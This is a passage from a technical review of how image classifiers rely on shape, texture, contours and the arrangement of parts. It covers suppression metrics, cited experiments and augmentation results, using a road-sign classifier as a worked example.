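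The result also depends on the grid size. With a 3 × 3 grid, eleven of the twelve networks, all but EfficientNet, lost more accuracy from the bilateral filter than from shuffling. Shape looks more important than texture only with the 6 × 6 grid, and the experiment gives no reason to consider that grid a fairer comparison with the filter than the 3 × 3 one.

### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, mainly object that a loss of accuracy depends both on how much the model relies on a cue and on how much information about the class the operation destroys. If a classifier relies equally on shape and texture, but an experimenter destroys 80% of the shape information and only 30% of the texture information, the classifier will seem to rely more on shape.

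The four image measures can't correct for this because they don't measure class information. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the problem by shifting an image five pixels sideways. The object is still easy to recognise, but edge similarity and gradient correlation fall steeply because they compare the two images position by position.

Their remedy is to estimate the damage on one scale for all operations, as follows.

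1. Describe each image with fixed, handcrafted features. The software divides the image into 1, 4 and 16 regions, which makes 21 in all. In each region and colour channel it applies wavelets, small wave patterns that record how much detail of each size and direction is present, and takes the logarithm of 1 plus the size of each value.
2. Using the 800 clean images only, reduce the features to at most 512 directions in which the images vary most. Within these, find the directions (at most 15) that best separate the 16 categories.
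3. Place the altered images in the same space, without refitting anything.
4. Measure how well the categories separate there.

For step 4, let z_i be the position of image i, μ_k the mean position of the n_k images in category k, and μ the mean of all images. The scatter between and within categories is

S_B = Σ_k n_k · |μ_k − μ|²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) |z_i − μ_k|²

and their ratio J = S_B / S_W is high when each category forms a tight cluster far from the others. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to S_W to avoid division by zero.) The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of this separation that the operation removes:

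SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

If two categories of equal size lie on a single line with means at −2 and +2, and the average squared distance between an image and its category's mean is 1, then J is 4. Blurring that moves the means to −1 and +1 without changing the average squared distance lowers J to 1, which gives an index of 0.75. If distortion doubles the average squared distance but doesn't move the means, J falls to 2 and the index is 0.5.

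Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to degrade texture and grid distortion to degrade shape. Grid distortion displaces a grid laid over the picture and stretches the picture smoothly to fit. Each setting of either operation gives one value of the index and one retained accuracy for each network. Where the index ranges of the two operations overlapped, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, for these operations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

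The objection applies to comparisons between cues, but not to comparisons between networks under the same operation, because every network receives the same damaged pictures. ResNet-50's improvement from 0.28 to 0.62 therefore holds even if one rejects the index.

### Matching or different operations?

The reversal may not be due to the index alone, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the main operations. They dropped patch shuffling because it creates seams and mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background. Before matching, they ran a pilot with one representative setting of each operation. Retained accuracy is in per cent.

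| CNN | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Mean | 68.3 | 72.3 |

Four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur, so matching changed the verdict for EfficientNet alone.

A rough calculation for ResNet-50, which doesn't use the index, suggests that the rest of the reversal came from changing the image operations. In the earlier experiment, the standard network kept 79.5% under the texture operation and 27.6% under fine shuffling, a gap of 52 points. In the pilot, the gap was 8 points in the opposite direction. Of the total change of 60 points, 45 came from replacing shuffling with distortion and 15 from replacing the bilateral filter with blur. These figures are only approximate because the two teams may have used different weights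 for ResNet-50 and scored its answers differently.

Matching the two settings makes their comparison more meaningful, because the difference between 68% and 72% means little if nobody knows whether the settings are equally destructive. Plotting the results for patch shuffling and the bilateral filter against the index could show how much the index matters by itself. If shuffling still reduced performance more than smoothing at equal index values, the disagreement would be due to the operations themselves.

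Both replacements also make texture look more important. Gaussian blur removes more fine detail than the bilateral filter, but it also weakens contours, with a gradient correlation of 0.57 in the pilot. A network that depends on sharp contours would lose accuracy under blur, and the experiment would count that loss as reliance on texture. Matching on the index can't prevent this, because the index estimates how much class information is lost, not which cue carried it.

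Grid distortion may have the opposite fault and remove too little shape. Its gradient correlation was only 0.015, lower than the 0.147 for fine shuffling, yet ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy. Moving edges out of line with the original is enough to ruin the correlation, but a warped cat still has ears and an unbroken outline. This supports Jiang and colleagues' criticism of the old measures and casts doubt on grid distortion as a test of reliance on contours.

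### Is the index a neutral yardstick?

The choice of features determines which settings count as equally damaging. If the wavelet features understate the damage from blur or overstate the damage from distortion, matching will pair a heavy blur with a light distortion, and any network will appear to rely on texture.

The features may exaggerate the damage from distortion because they depend on where detail occurs. Moving an ear by ten pixels changes them even though the ear is still recognisable. They may also exaggerate the damage from blur, which removes the detail in the finest wavelet bands, because the logarithm gives faint detail more weight than it would otherwise have. The design doesn't show which effect is larger. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but these only change how distances between groups of points are measured, so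 they do little to validate the features. They accept that their conclusion depends on the feature space, as well as on the operations, models and data.

A second problem is that they fitted the space to the same 800 clean images that set the baseline. With up to 512 directions to choose from, the software can find some that separate those particular images by accident. If it kept all 512 and the features had nothing to do with the categories, an average of 512/799, or 64%, of the variance along the 15 chosen directions would still lie between categories. For 800 new images, the figure would be about 2%. Real features do carry class information, so not all of the separation is accidental, but an operation could still get a high index partly by disturbing accidental patterns that no classifier uses. Fitting the space on half of the images and computing the index on the other half would remove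 most of the problem. The five-pixel shift would also be a good test, because its index should be close to zero.

The index is also zero when an operation moves every image by the same amount in the feature space, because the distances between the images stay the same. A trained network may still fail on these images because none of them look like those it learned from. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a related ambiguity in tests that delete the pixels that seem most important to a network's answer. Accuracy may fall because those pixels mattered or only because images with holes differ from the training images.

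### Measuring the damage by retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed improving the deletion tests by also deleting the pixels from the training images, training a new network on them and measuring its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a fall in its accuracy indicates lost information rather than unfamiliar input.

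The same method can serve as a yardstick for cue suppression. Write A(s) for the original model's accuracy at strength s, as before, and R(s) for the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images altered at that strength. The original model's loss then splits into two parts:

A(0) − A(s) = [A(0) − R(s)] + [R(s) − A(s)]

The part in the first bracket is damage, since even a network trained for the altered pictures can't recover it. The remainder is accuracy that the pictures still allow but the original model doesn't achieve. Here are some invented figures for the road-sign classifier, in per cent:

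| Operation | Clean accuracy | Original model | Retrained network | Damage | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the surface | 98 | 78 | 96 | 2 | 18 |
| Shuffling the parts | 98 | 60 | 70 | 28 | 10 |

Shuffling causes a larger total loss than smoothing, 38 points against 20, but most of that loss comes from destroying information a classifier needs. Smoothing destroys almost none of that information, so the loss of 18 of those 20 points suggests that the model relies on surface texture more than it has to.

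The remainder still reflects both the original model's reliance on the removed cue and its unfamiliarity with smoothed pictures, which it has never seen. Another difficulty, raised in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), is that a retrained network may use information that the original model ignored. This can mislead anyone who wants to explain the original model, but it is useful for estimating damage, where the aim is to find out what information remains.

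Training time needn't rule the method out. Burgert and colleagues took about ten days to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one graphics processor, but only half an hour to two hours to train on each of their smaller photograph collections.

Human accuracy can also be used to compare the strength of the two operations. In the experiment with 20 participants, people kept 0.98 of their accuracy under the bilateral filter and 0.97 under 3 × 3 shuffling, so the two operations were about equally harmful to them. By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depends slightly more on texture, since it kept 0.80 of its accuracy under the filter and 0.83 under shuffling. But human accuracy is no more neutral a measure than the wavelets, because people recognise objects largely by shape and may hardly notice when texture is removed. Matching operations on human accuracy will therefore tend to pair a strong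 texture operation with a weak shape operation.

### Other operations, other answers

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) ran a suppression test on 43 networks using different operations. To remove texture, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which repeatedly spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, until the picture resembles a smooth cartoon. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a piece from a random place in the same picture. They also tried shuffling squares on an 8 × 8 grid and diamonds of similar size.

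The table puts their results for ResNet-50 beside the earlier ones. The percentages are retained accuracy.

| Study | Texture operation | Accuracy kept | Shape operation | Accuracy kept | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | Bilateral filter | 80% | Squares, 6 × 6 | 28% | Shape |
| Burgert and colleagues | Bilateral filter | 80% | Squares, 3 × 3 | 83% | Texture |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gaussian blur | 64% | Grid distortion | 72% | Texture |
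| Heinert and colleagues | Diffusion | 25% | Irregular cells | 85% | Texture |
| Heinert and colleagues | Diffusion | 25% | Squares, 8 × 8 | 77% | Texture |
| Heinert and colleagues | Diffusion | 25% | Diamonds | 7% | Shape |

Turning the squares into diamonds reverses the conclusion for the same network. Diamonds are unlikely to destroy so much more shape than squares of similar size, so the network is probably reacting to something else in the pictures.

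The results for squares also differ between studies. On an 8 × 8 grid, the network that Heinert and colleagues tested kept 77% of its accuracy, while in the seam experiment the standard ResNet-50 kept 7% and the version with modern training kept 34%. Studies that use a "ResNet-50" share an architecture, but their weights, test pictures and scoring rules can differ.

Heinert and colleagues account for unequal damage differently, by dividing each of a network's two accuracies by its average over all 43 networks before comparing them. Their score exceeds 0.5 when a network does better without texture than without shape, relative to the average network. This is a sensible way to rank networks, but it can't show whether CNNs in general rely more on shape or on texture, because the average network is the baseline. They chose the irregular cells partly because the resulting ranking agreed well with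 the conflict test's (a rank correlation of 0.91, against −0.30 with diamonds), so this agreement is weak evidence that either test is right.

Their most useful contribution here is to test the two operations on networks whose dependence on texture or shape is known in advance. They trained one ResNet-101 on images made of shuffled squares, which forces it to use texture, and another on images repainted in the style of paintings, which pushes it towards shape. The network trained on squares scored 5% after diffusion and 66% on irregular cells, while the one trained on repainted images scored 42% and 31%. The pair of operations can therefore distinguish the two networks.

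*The Shape of Events* provides similar evidence for squares. It trained CNNs of several designs to imitate a network trained on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than ordinary pictures. These CNNs shifted towards shape in the conflict test, and their accuracy fell more steeply as the grid became finer, under both patch shuffling and patch rotation. The accuracy drop from shuffling therefore seems to track the use of shape, although seams and background pieces make its absolute size hard to interpret.

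### A procedure for one's own model

Engineers who want to know what their classifier relies on could proceed as follows.

1. Choose at least two operations for each cue that work in different ways. For a road sign, the bilateral filter and edge-enhancing diffusion would do for texture, patch shuffling and grid distortion for shape, and greyscale and channel shuffling for colour. Check that the labels survive. Patch rotation, for example, might turn a keep-right arrow into a keep-left one.
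2. Draw the test images at random from the collection, without regard to any network's confidence.
3. Run each operation at five or six strengths, from barely visible to unrecognisable. At each strength, record the four image measures and the model's accuracy. For shuffling, also test the intact signs with seams pasted on.
4. Estimate the damage at each strength with a retrained network, and ask people to label a sample as well.
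5. Run the operations on two networks with known dependence, one trained on shuffled images and one on repainted images. Discard any operation that fails to tell them apart.
6. Compare the model's accuracy under each texture operation with its accuracy under each shape operation, at equal damage. Two operations per cue make four comparisons. Conclude that one cue matters more only if all four agree over the range of damage that the operations share.

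Suppose the engineers choose strengths at which a retrained network still scores 95%. Suppose also that their classifier scores 93% with the bilateral filter and 91% with diffusion, the two texture operations, and 62% with shuffling and 78% with grid distortion, the two shape operations. Both shape operations lower accuracy more than either texture operation, so the classifier relies more on shape. If it had scored 92% with grid distortion, that operation would have lowered accuracy less than diffusion did. The engineers should then report the four results without ranking shape against texture.

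They need the ranking only to choose between augmenting surfaces and augmenting contours. They can run the texture operations alone to decide whether dirty copies are worth making at all. If the model loses little under both texture operations, at strengths that resemble real dirt, they would have good reason to work on something else.

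## Separating contours, outlines and the arrangement of parts

If dirt does little harm, the road-sign engineers will probably look at shape next. A chipped edge, a bent plate and a misplaced digit all change a sign's shape, but a classifier could tolerate one and fail on another. The engineers can't use patch shuffling to find out which, because it cuts through edges, breaks the outline and moves the parts all at once.

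Short edge segments are pieces of contour that fit inside a small window, such as one corner of a stop sign. The closed outline is the complete boundary, which for a stop sign is an octagon. The arrangement of parts is their position relative to one another, which distinguishes a speed limit of 80 from a meaningless 08. A network limited to small windows could detect all eight corners of a stop sign without detecting that they form an octagon.

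### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

Researchers disagreed early on about whether CNNs use more than short edges. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, argued that networks trained on photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Their networks recognised about 40% of plain silhouettes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, came to suspect that local features explained such successes. They tested two ImageNet CNNs and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. These are the results for the better one, VGG-19:

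| Test images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in red on white | 9 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in white on black | 7 of 40 |
| Outline drawings of the same silhouettes | 3 of 40 |
| Photographs of glass figurines | 2 of 20 |

The first four rows contain exactly the same shapes, so a network's score for "shape" depends heavily on how the experimenter draws them. For a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines, the network's wrong answers included "warplane" and "stretcher", which have straight edges but otherwise don't resemble a bear.

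Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. In one, they scrambled the parts but kept most of their edges. In the other, they gave the silhouette a sawtooth border, which changed the edges but kept the overall outline.

| Version | VGG-19 | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 of 6 | 97% (on other silhouettes) |
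| Parts scrambled | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Sawtooth border | 0 of 6 | 92% |

They concluded that CNNs use local edges but have no access to global shape. The contrast is striking, but six images and one network are weak evidence for such a general claim. Scrambling kept whole parts as well as short edges, so the network may have used fairly large pieces. Scrambling also lowered the probability of the correct labels, which was on average 2.26 times as high before scrambling. The sawtooth border added new edges as well as disrupting the old ones. VGG-19 often labelled these images as poodles and other curly-coated dogs, so some of the failures may have occurred because the teeth resemble fur.

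In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) used a simpler alteration, flipping the lower half of animal silhouettes and rejoining it to the upper half. They found that networks lacked people's sensitivity to how the pieces fit together. Doshi and colleagues point out that this flip leaves a symmetrical silhouette unchanged.

In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder describe an alteration that changes the outline gradually, unlike scrambling or flipping. They treat the outline as a sum of waves running around the boundary and remove the finer ones, so the silhouette loses its small bumps. They report that people are much more sensitive than networks to the coarse waves, which carry the overall form.

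### Later models on silhouettes

Recent models recognise silhouettes well. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from 16 categories, and 34 were more accurate than people. Some of the improvement since 2018 comes from an easier test, because VGG-19 had to choose among 1,000 labels in the 2018 test. For the 15 models that don't answer in words, Athreya and Malladi used other silhouettes to estimate how each model typically represents each category.

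VGG-19 could name most of the scrambled silhouettes from what remained of their contours. This is evidence against the argument that silhouettes force a model to use global shape because they have no texture. A model could therefore classify intact silhouettes accurately using a local strategy.

Comparing errors gives a little more information. Athreya and Malladi measured whether models and people fail on the same images:

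κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance at their accuracies. If both are right on 75% of images, chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. An observed agreement of 0.81 then gives a κ of about 0.49. Only four of the 34 models were as consistent with people as people were with each other, and the median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. This suggests that most of the models use somewhat different information from people, though it doesn't show what that information is.

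Vision-language models still have trouble with less familiar or less complete shapes. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that their performance relative to people was much better on outlines and silhouettes than on objects that overlap or hide each other. According to *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), they also recognised abstract shapes much worse than the shapes of familiar objects.

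### Telling closed contours from open ones

Deciding whether a line closes on itself seems to require following it all the way round. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, tested whether a CNN could learn to tell closed contours from open ones. The images showed black lines on grey. Each contained a main figure of three to nine straight lines, closed in one class and open in the other, and several distractors of one or two lines.

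A ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, trained further on these images, correctly classified 99.95% of new images of the same kind. People asked which of two images contained the closed figure were right 88% of the time. These results might suggest that the network had learned what "closed" means, perhaps better than the people had.

The team then tested the network on 15 altered sets without further training:

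| Accuracy | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Stayed high (7 sets) | Curved contours (two sets), more lines in the main figure, no distractors, asymmetric distractors, curved open distractors, an added dashed closed distractor |
| Fell (2 sets) | Very large contours, images converted to two brightness levels |
| Near chance (6 sets) | Different line widths (three sets), different line colours (two sets), dashed curved lines |

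None of these alterations changes whether the main figure is closed. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black, so line colour made little difference to them.

Funke and colleagues also looked for an easier way to solve the original task. They trained BagNet-33, a CNN that can only use evidence from image patches 33 pixels wide, and it reached nearly 90% accuracy. The distractor lines were all at least 32 pixels long, so a loose end on a shorter line almost always meant that the main figure was open. A network could detect such a line in a small window without following any contour.

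ResNet-50 had probably not relied much on this loose-end rule. The asymmetric distractors often contained short lines that hid the loose ends, and BagNet-33 failed on these images while ResNet-50 did well. ResNet-50 had thus learned something more general than the rule but less general than the human concept.

High accuracy on the original images shows only that the network learned some rule that separates the two sets. Success on altered images excludes some simpler rules. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network might determine closure correctly for thin black lines but not respond to thick or white ones. Funke and colleagues accept that the failures they observed don't prove the network lacks the concept of closure.

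For the same reason, engineers who train a classifier on artificially bent signs should also test it on signs bent artificially in a different way and on photographs of real bent signs. A BagNet trained on the same images would show how much of the task a model can solve from small pieces of each image.

### Joining fragments into an object

A branch in front of a sign breaks the sign's outline into pieces that the classifier has to combine. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, studied a similar problem with 48 everyday objects from 12 categories. They extracted each object's contours and replaced them with separate marks at nine densities, from 12% to 100% of the number that fits without overlap. The marks were either short lines that followed the contour's direction or spots, which show only its position.

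Fifty people took part. Half saw images made of lines and half saw images made of spots, each for a fifth of a second. The team also tested 1,038 models. For each density, they fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal values, using 120 other fragmented images. Some models also answered directly with their ImageNet labels.

Most models did about as well as people on colour photographs and complete contours, but much worse on fragments. The accuracies below come from the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results, so they are approximate. Guessing would give 8%.

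| Observer | 12% of marks | 35% of marks | 100% of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Models with a fitted classifier | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Models using ImageNet labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |

With very few marks, the models with a fitted classifier matched people's accuracy, but they differed from people in how much they gained from additional contour. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, was a clear exception and came close to human accuracy without any fitting.

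Training-set size explained most of the variation between models (a correlation of 0.81). Computation per image explained far less (0.33), and architecture mattered little. Only models trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. But the comparison includes small networks that the team trained on as few as 500 images, which would do badly at almost any recognition task, so the correlation doesn't show that more data improves the joining of contours in particular.

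A better measure for that is what Lonnqvist and colleagues call integration bias:

integration bias = accuracy with lines − accuracy with spots

An observer who uses the direction of each mark to join it to its neighbours should do better with lines. People did, and the models did too on average, but by a smaller margin. Integration bias increased with training-set size (correlation 0.59). The team takes this as evidence that networks learn contour integration from data. This is plausible, but a network near chance on both versions can't show a large bias, so general competence may explain part of the correlation. Among 50 of the models, integration bias also correlated with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

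The team then trained small ResNets on ImageNet photographs together with fragmented copies. The networks got better at recognising fragmented images and showed a higher shape bias in the conflict test than a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, but they lost a little accuracy on colour images. Adding only copies made of spots also raised shape bias, so the increase didn't depend on seeing the direction of each edge. Adding complete contours had little or no effect.

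In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether distant parts of a contour affect how a network fills a gap. They used masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of images. They hid one segment of a broken contour, kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five segments farther away. In their examples, this changed what the network filled in, often making it weaker or more blurred, so the result depended on more than the adjacent edges.

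Li and colleagues then continued training one copy of the network on 100,000 photographs and another on altered versions that kept much of the texture but disrupted the objects' overall structure. In tests on shapes with hidden boundaries, the first copy scored 0.52 and the second 0.26 for agreement with the expected boundary, on a scale from 0 to 1. When one arm of a cross was hidden, the first copy tended to restore the arm, while the second drew a straight edge across the gap. Each copy was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is a reason for caution about augmentations that break up objects.

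### Visual anagrams

A fragmented object still has its parts in the right places, so recognising it doesn't test whether a network uses their arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested this directly with pairs of images made of the same 16 square patches in different orders. For example, the patches show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

To make a pair, they used an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the generator computes one correction that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. The software moves the second correction back into the original order and adds the two:

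correction = e(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹( e(Π(z), elephant) )

Here z is the picture so far, e is the generator's correction, Π rearranges the patches and Π⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. The finished set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories.

The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both images correctly:

CSS = pairs with both images correct / all pairs

Both images in a pair must be classified correctly. A network that ignored arrangement would give them the same label, so it could classify half of all images correctly and still score zero. Random guessing among nine categories gives a score of 1/81, or about 1%. Losing sensitivity to texture can't raise this score by itself, although it can raise shape bias.

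| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (vision transformer) | Images with captions | 78% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Images with captions | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (vision transformer) | Images without labels | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Images with class labels | 24% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | Images with class labels | 17% |
| BagNets (CNNs limited to small pieces) | Images with class labels | 1% to 6% |

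The best models scored close to people, who saw each image for three quarters of a second. ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models, since it is almost the same for the SigLIP model (75%) and the ViT-B/16 trained on class labels (76%). With 72 pairs, a score of 24% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the test is too imprecise to distinguish this ViT-B/16 from ResNet-50. Both are clearly below the best models, but the reason is less certain because the models differ in their training images as well as their training methods.

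To find out how the better models did it, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in one part of DINOv2 at a time. The score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers, when patches could exchange information only with those one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they could do so only with patches farther away. The ViT-B/16 trained on class labels depended less on distant patches.

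They also compared the internal values that different images produced. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, images made of the same patches produced the most similar values, whatever the images showed. In later layers, two wolves made of different patches produced more similar values than a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches. This change did not occur at any layer of ResNet-50.

The configural score correlates only moderately with shape bias, at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both raise shape bias, but they barely changed the configural score, so they added little or no sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

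A network could also recognise the animals from the places where patches meet, since these change when the patches move. The BagNets' low scores are evidence against very local clues of this kind, but they don't rule out clues in somewhat larger windows. BagNets might also score poorly because generated paintings are unlike their training photographs. The evidence from inside DINOv2 is more convincing, because its score depends on information exchanged between distant patches.

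### Choosing an operation and an augmentation

For road signs, these experiments suggest the following tests and augmentations. No study here has tried the augmentations on road signs.

| Kind of shape | Operation that disturbs it | What the operation leaves intact | Augmentation that would vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short edge segments | Give the border small teeth or chips | Overall outline and arrangement of parts | Chips and small dents at random places along the edge |
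| Closed outline | Remove stretches of the boundary | The remaining edges and the positions of the parts | Branches or posts across the boundary; smooth bends that change the outline without breaking it |
| Arrangement of parts | Rearrange patches or whole symbols | The contents of each patch or symbol | Small shifts of the symbols with the label kept; larger rearrangements with a corrected label |

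Labels need the most care when engineers augment the arrangement of parts. Moving both digits of an 80 sign slightly to the left keeps its meaning, but moving an arrow from one side of a sign to the other may not. If the engineers shuffle the parts thoroughly and keep the old label, they teach the classifier to ignore arrangement. They could instead label shuffled signs "not a valid sign", provided they also shuffle some images of other objects so the classifier can't recognise that class by the seams between the shuffled pieces.

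## How training data and augmentation make a model sensitive to a cue

A stop sign has an octagonal outline, a red face and the word STOP. In a clean dataset of road signs, any one of these cues is enough to identify it, so a classifier could reach a low training error by learning only one. Suppression and conflict tests measure which cue a trained model depends on, but engineers who want to change that dependence also need to know how training produces it.

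### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the class in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. Availability covers anything that makes a network use a cue more than its predictivity would justify.

To vary the two independently, they built artificial data sets with two classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Each item has two hidden values, a "core" value z_c and a "shortcut" value z_s, and both tend to have the same sign as y. The predictivity of either value is

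ρ = the probability that the value has the same sign as y

The network receives only a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each value appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but no more informative.

The best possible classifier uses both values to some extent, so the team measured the excess:

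shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance runs from −1 for a classifier that uses only the core value to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

When the two values were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core value 90%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The bias toward the more available value was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

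The advantage of a stronger cue may begin early in training. In a linear classifier, each training step changes the weight on a cue in proportion to the cue's strength, α, and the cue's contribution to the output is that weight times α. Early in training, the contribution therefore grows in proportion to α², so a cue four times as strong as another contributes sixteen times as much. A linear classifier can correct this imbalance with enough training, but a non-linear one may settle on a solution that still relies on the stronger cue.

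Hermann and colleagues then used pictures of a circle and a square. The shapes' colours carried the two values, and their sizes set availability. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle when it was the more available shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This supports the earlier objection that conflict images favour texture by spreading it over the whole background. In another experiment that they cite, networks classified images by shape more often as the experimenters faded the background texture.

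Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut became more correlated with the correct label. The measure could also miss one shortcut when the network learned another sooner. A road-sign team can estimate the predictivity of red by counting signs, but has no comparably simple way to measure its availability.

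### Why cropping favours texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, once with shape labels and once with texture labels. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two tasks then differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and time. BagNet-17, which uses only small windows of the image, learned the small letters more easily. Ordinary CNNs can therefore learn shape when only shape predicts the label, which suggests that ImageNet training is the main source of their texture bias.

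Random cropping is part of that training. The team compared it with centre cropping, which always keeps the middle of the picture, and measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.28 | 0.38 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
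| ResNet-50 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Their explanation is that cropping makes shape a less reliable guide. With the usual minimum crop size of 8% of the picture, nearly half of the crops show less than half of it. Different crops cut off different parts of a large animal's outline, but a patch of its fur still looks like fur. Suppose that the outline identifies the class in 95% of whole pictures and the surface does so in 90%. If half of the training images are crops in which the outline identifies the class only 60% of the time, its predictivity falls to about 78%, and the surface, still at 90%, becomes the better cue. Shape bias increased steadily as they raised the minimum crop size, which supports this explanation, though accuracy on ImageNet fell.

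Small crops also leave short pieces of contour intact, so cropping may favour local shape as well as texture. The conflict test can't distinguish the two, because some of its "textures" contain small contours. Cropping could therefore partly explain why older CNNs lost so much accuracy under fine patch shuffling.

### Colour distortion, noise and blur

The same team tried six other augmentations on ResNet-50, applying each to a random half of the training images and keeping the random crops. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are percentages of the conflict images.

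| Augmentation | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.20 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 0.19 | 10.8 | 45.1 | 75.7 |
| Cutout (blanking out a square) | 0.21 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 76.9 |
| Sobel filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.25 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 71.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.25 | 14.1 | 41.7 | 75.8 |
| Colour distortion | 0.26 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
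| Gaussian noise | 0.31 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 75.6 |

Noise and blur damage fine surface detail more than outlines, and colour distortion makes colour unreliable. These augmentations presumably work by making those cues less predictive, whereas cropping makes shape less predictive. Rotating images by 90 degrees leaves surface patterns as informative as before, which may be why it didn't help.

The effects added up when Hermann, Chen and Kornblith combined the augmentations. Each row of the table below includes the changes from the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

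| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 0.20 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 0.26 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 0.31 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 0.36 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + minimum crop of 64% | 0.49 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + augmentation of 75% of images | 0.55 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
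| + three times as much training | 0.62 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

(The shape and texture figures in the blur row are identical to those for noise alone in the previous table, so one set may be a copying error.)

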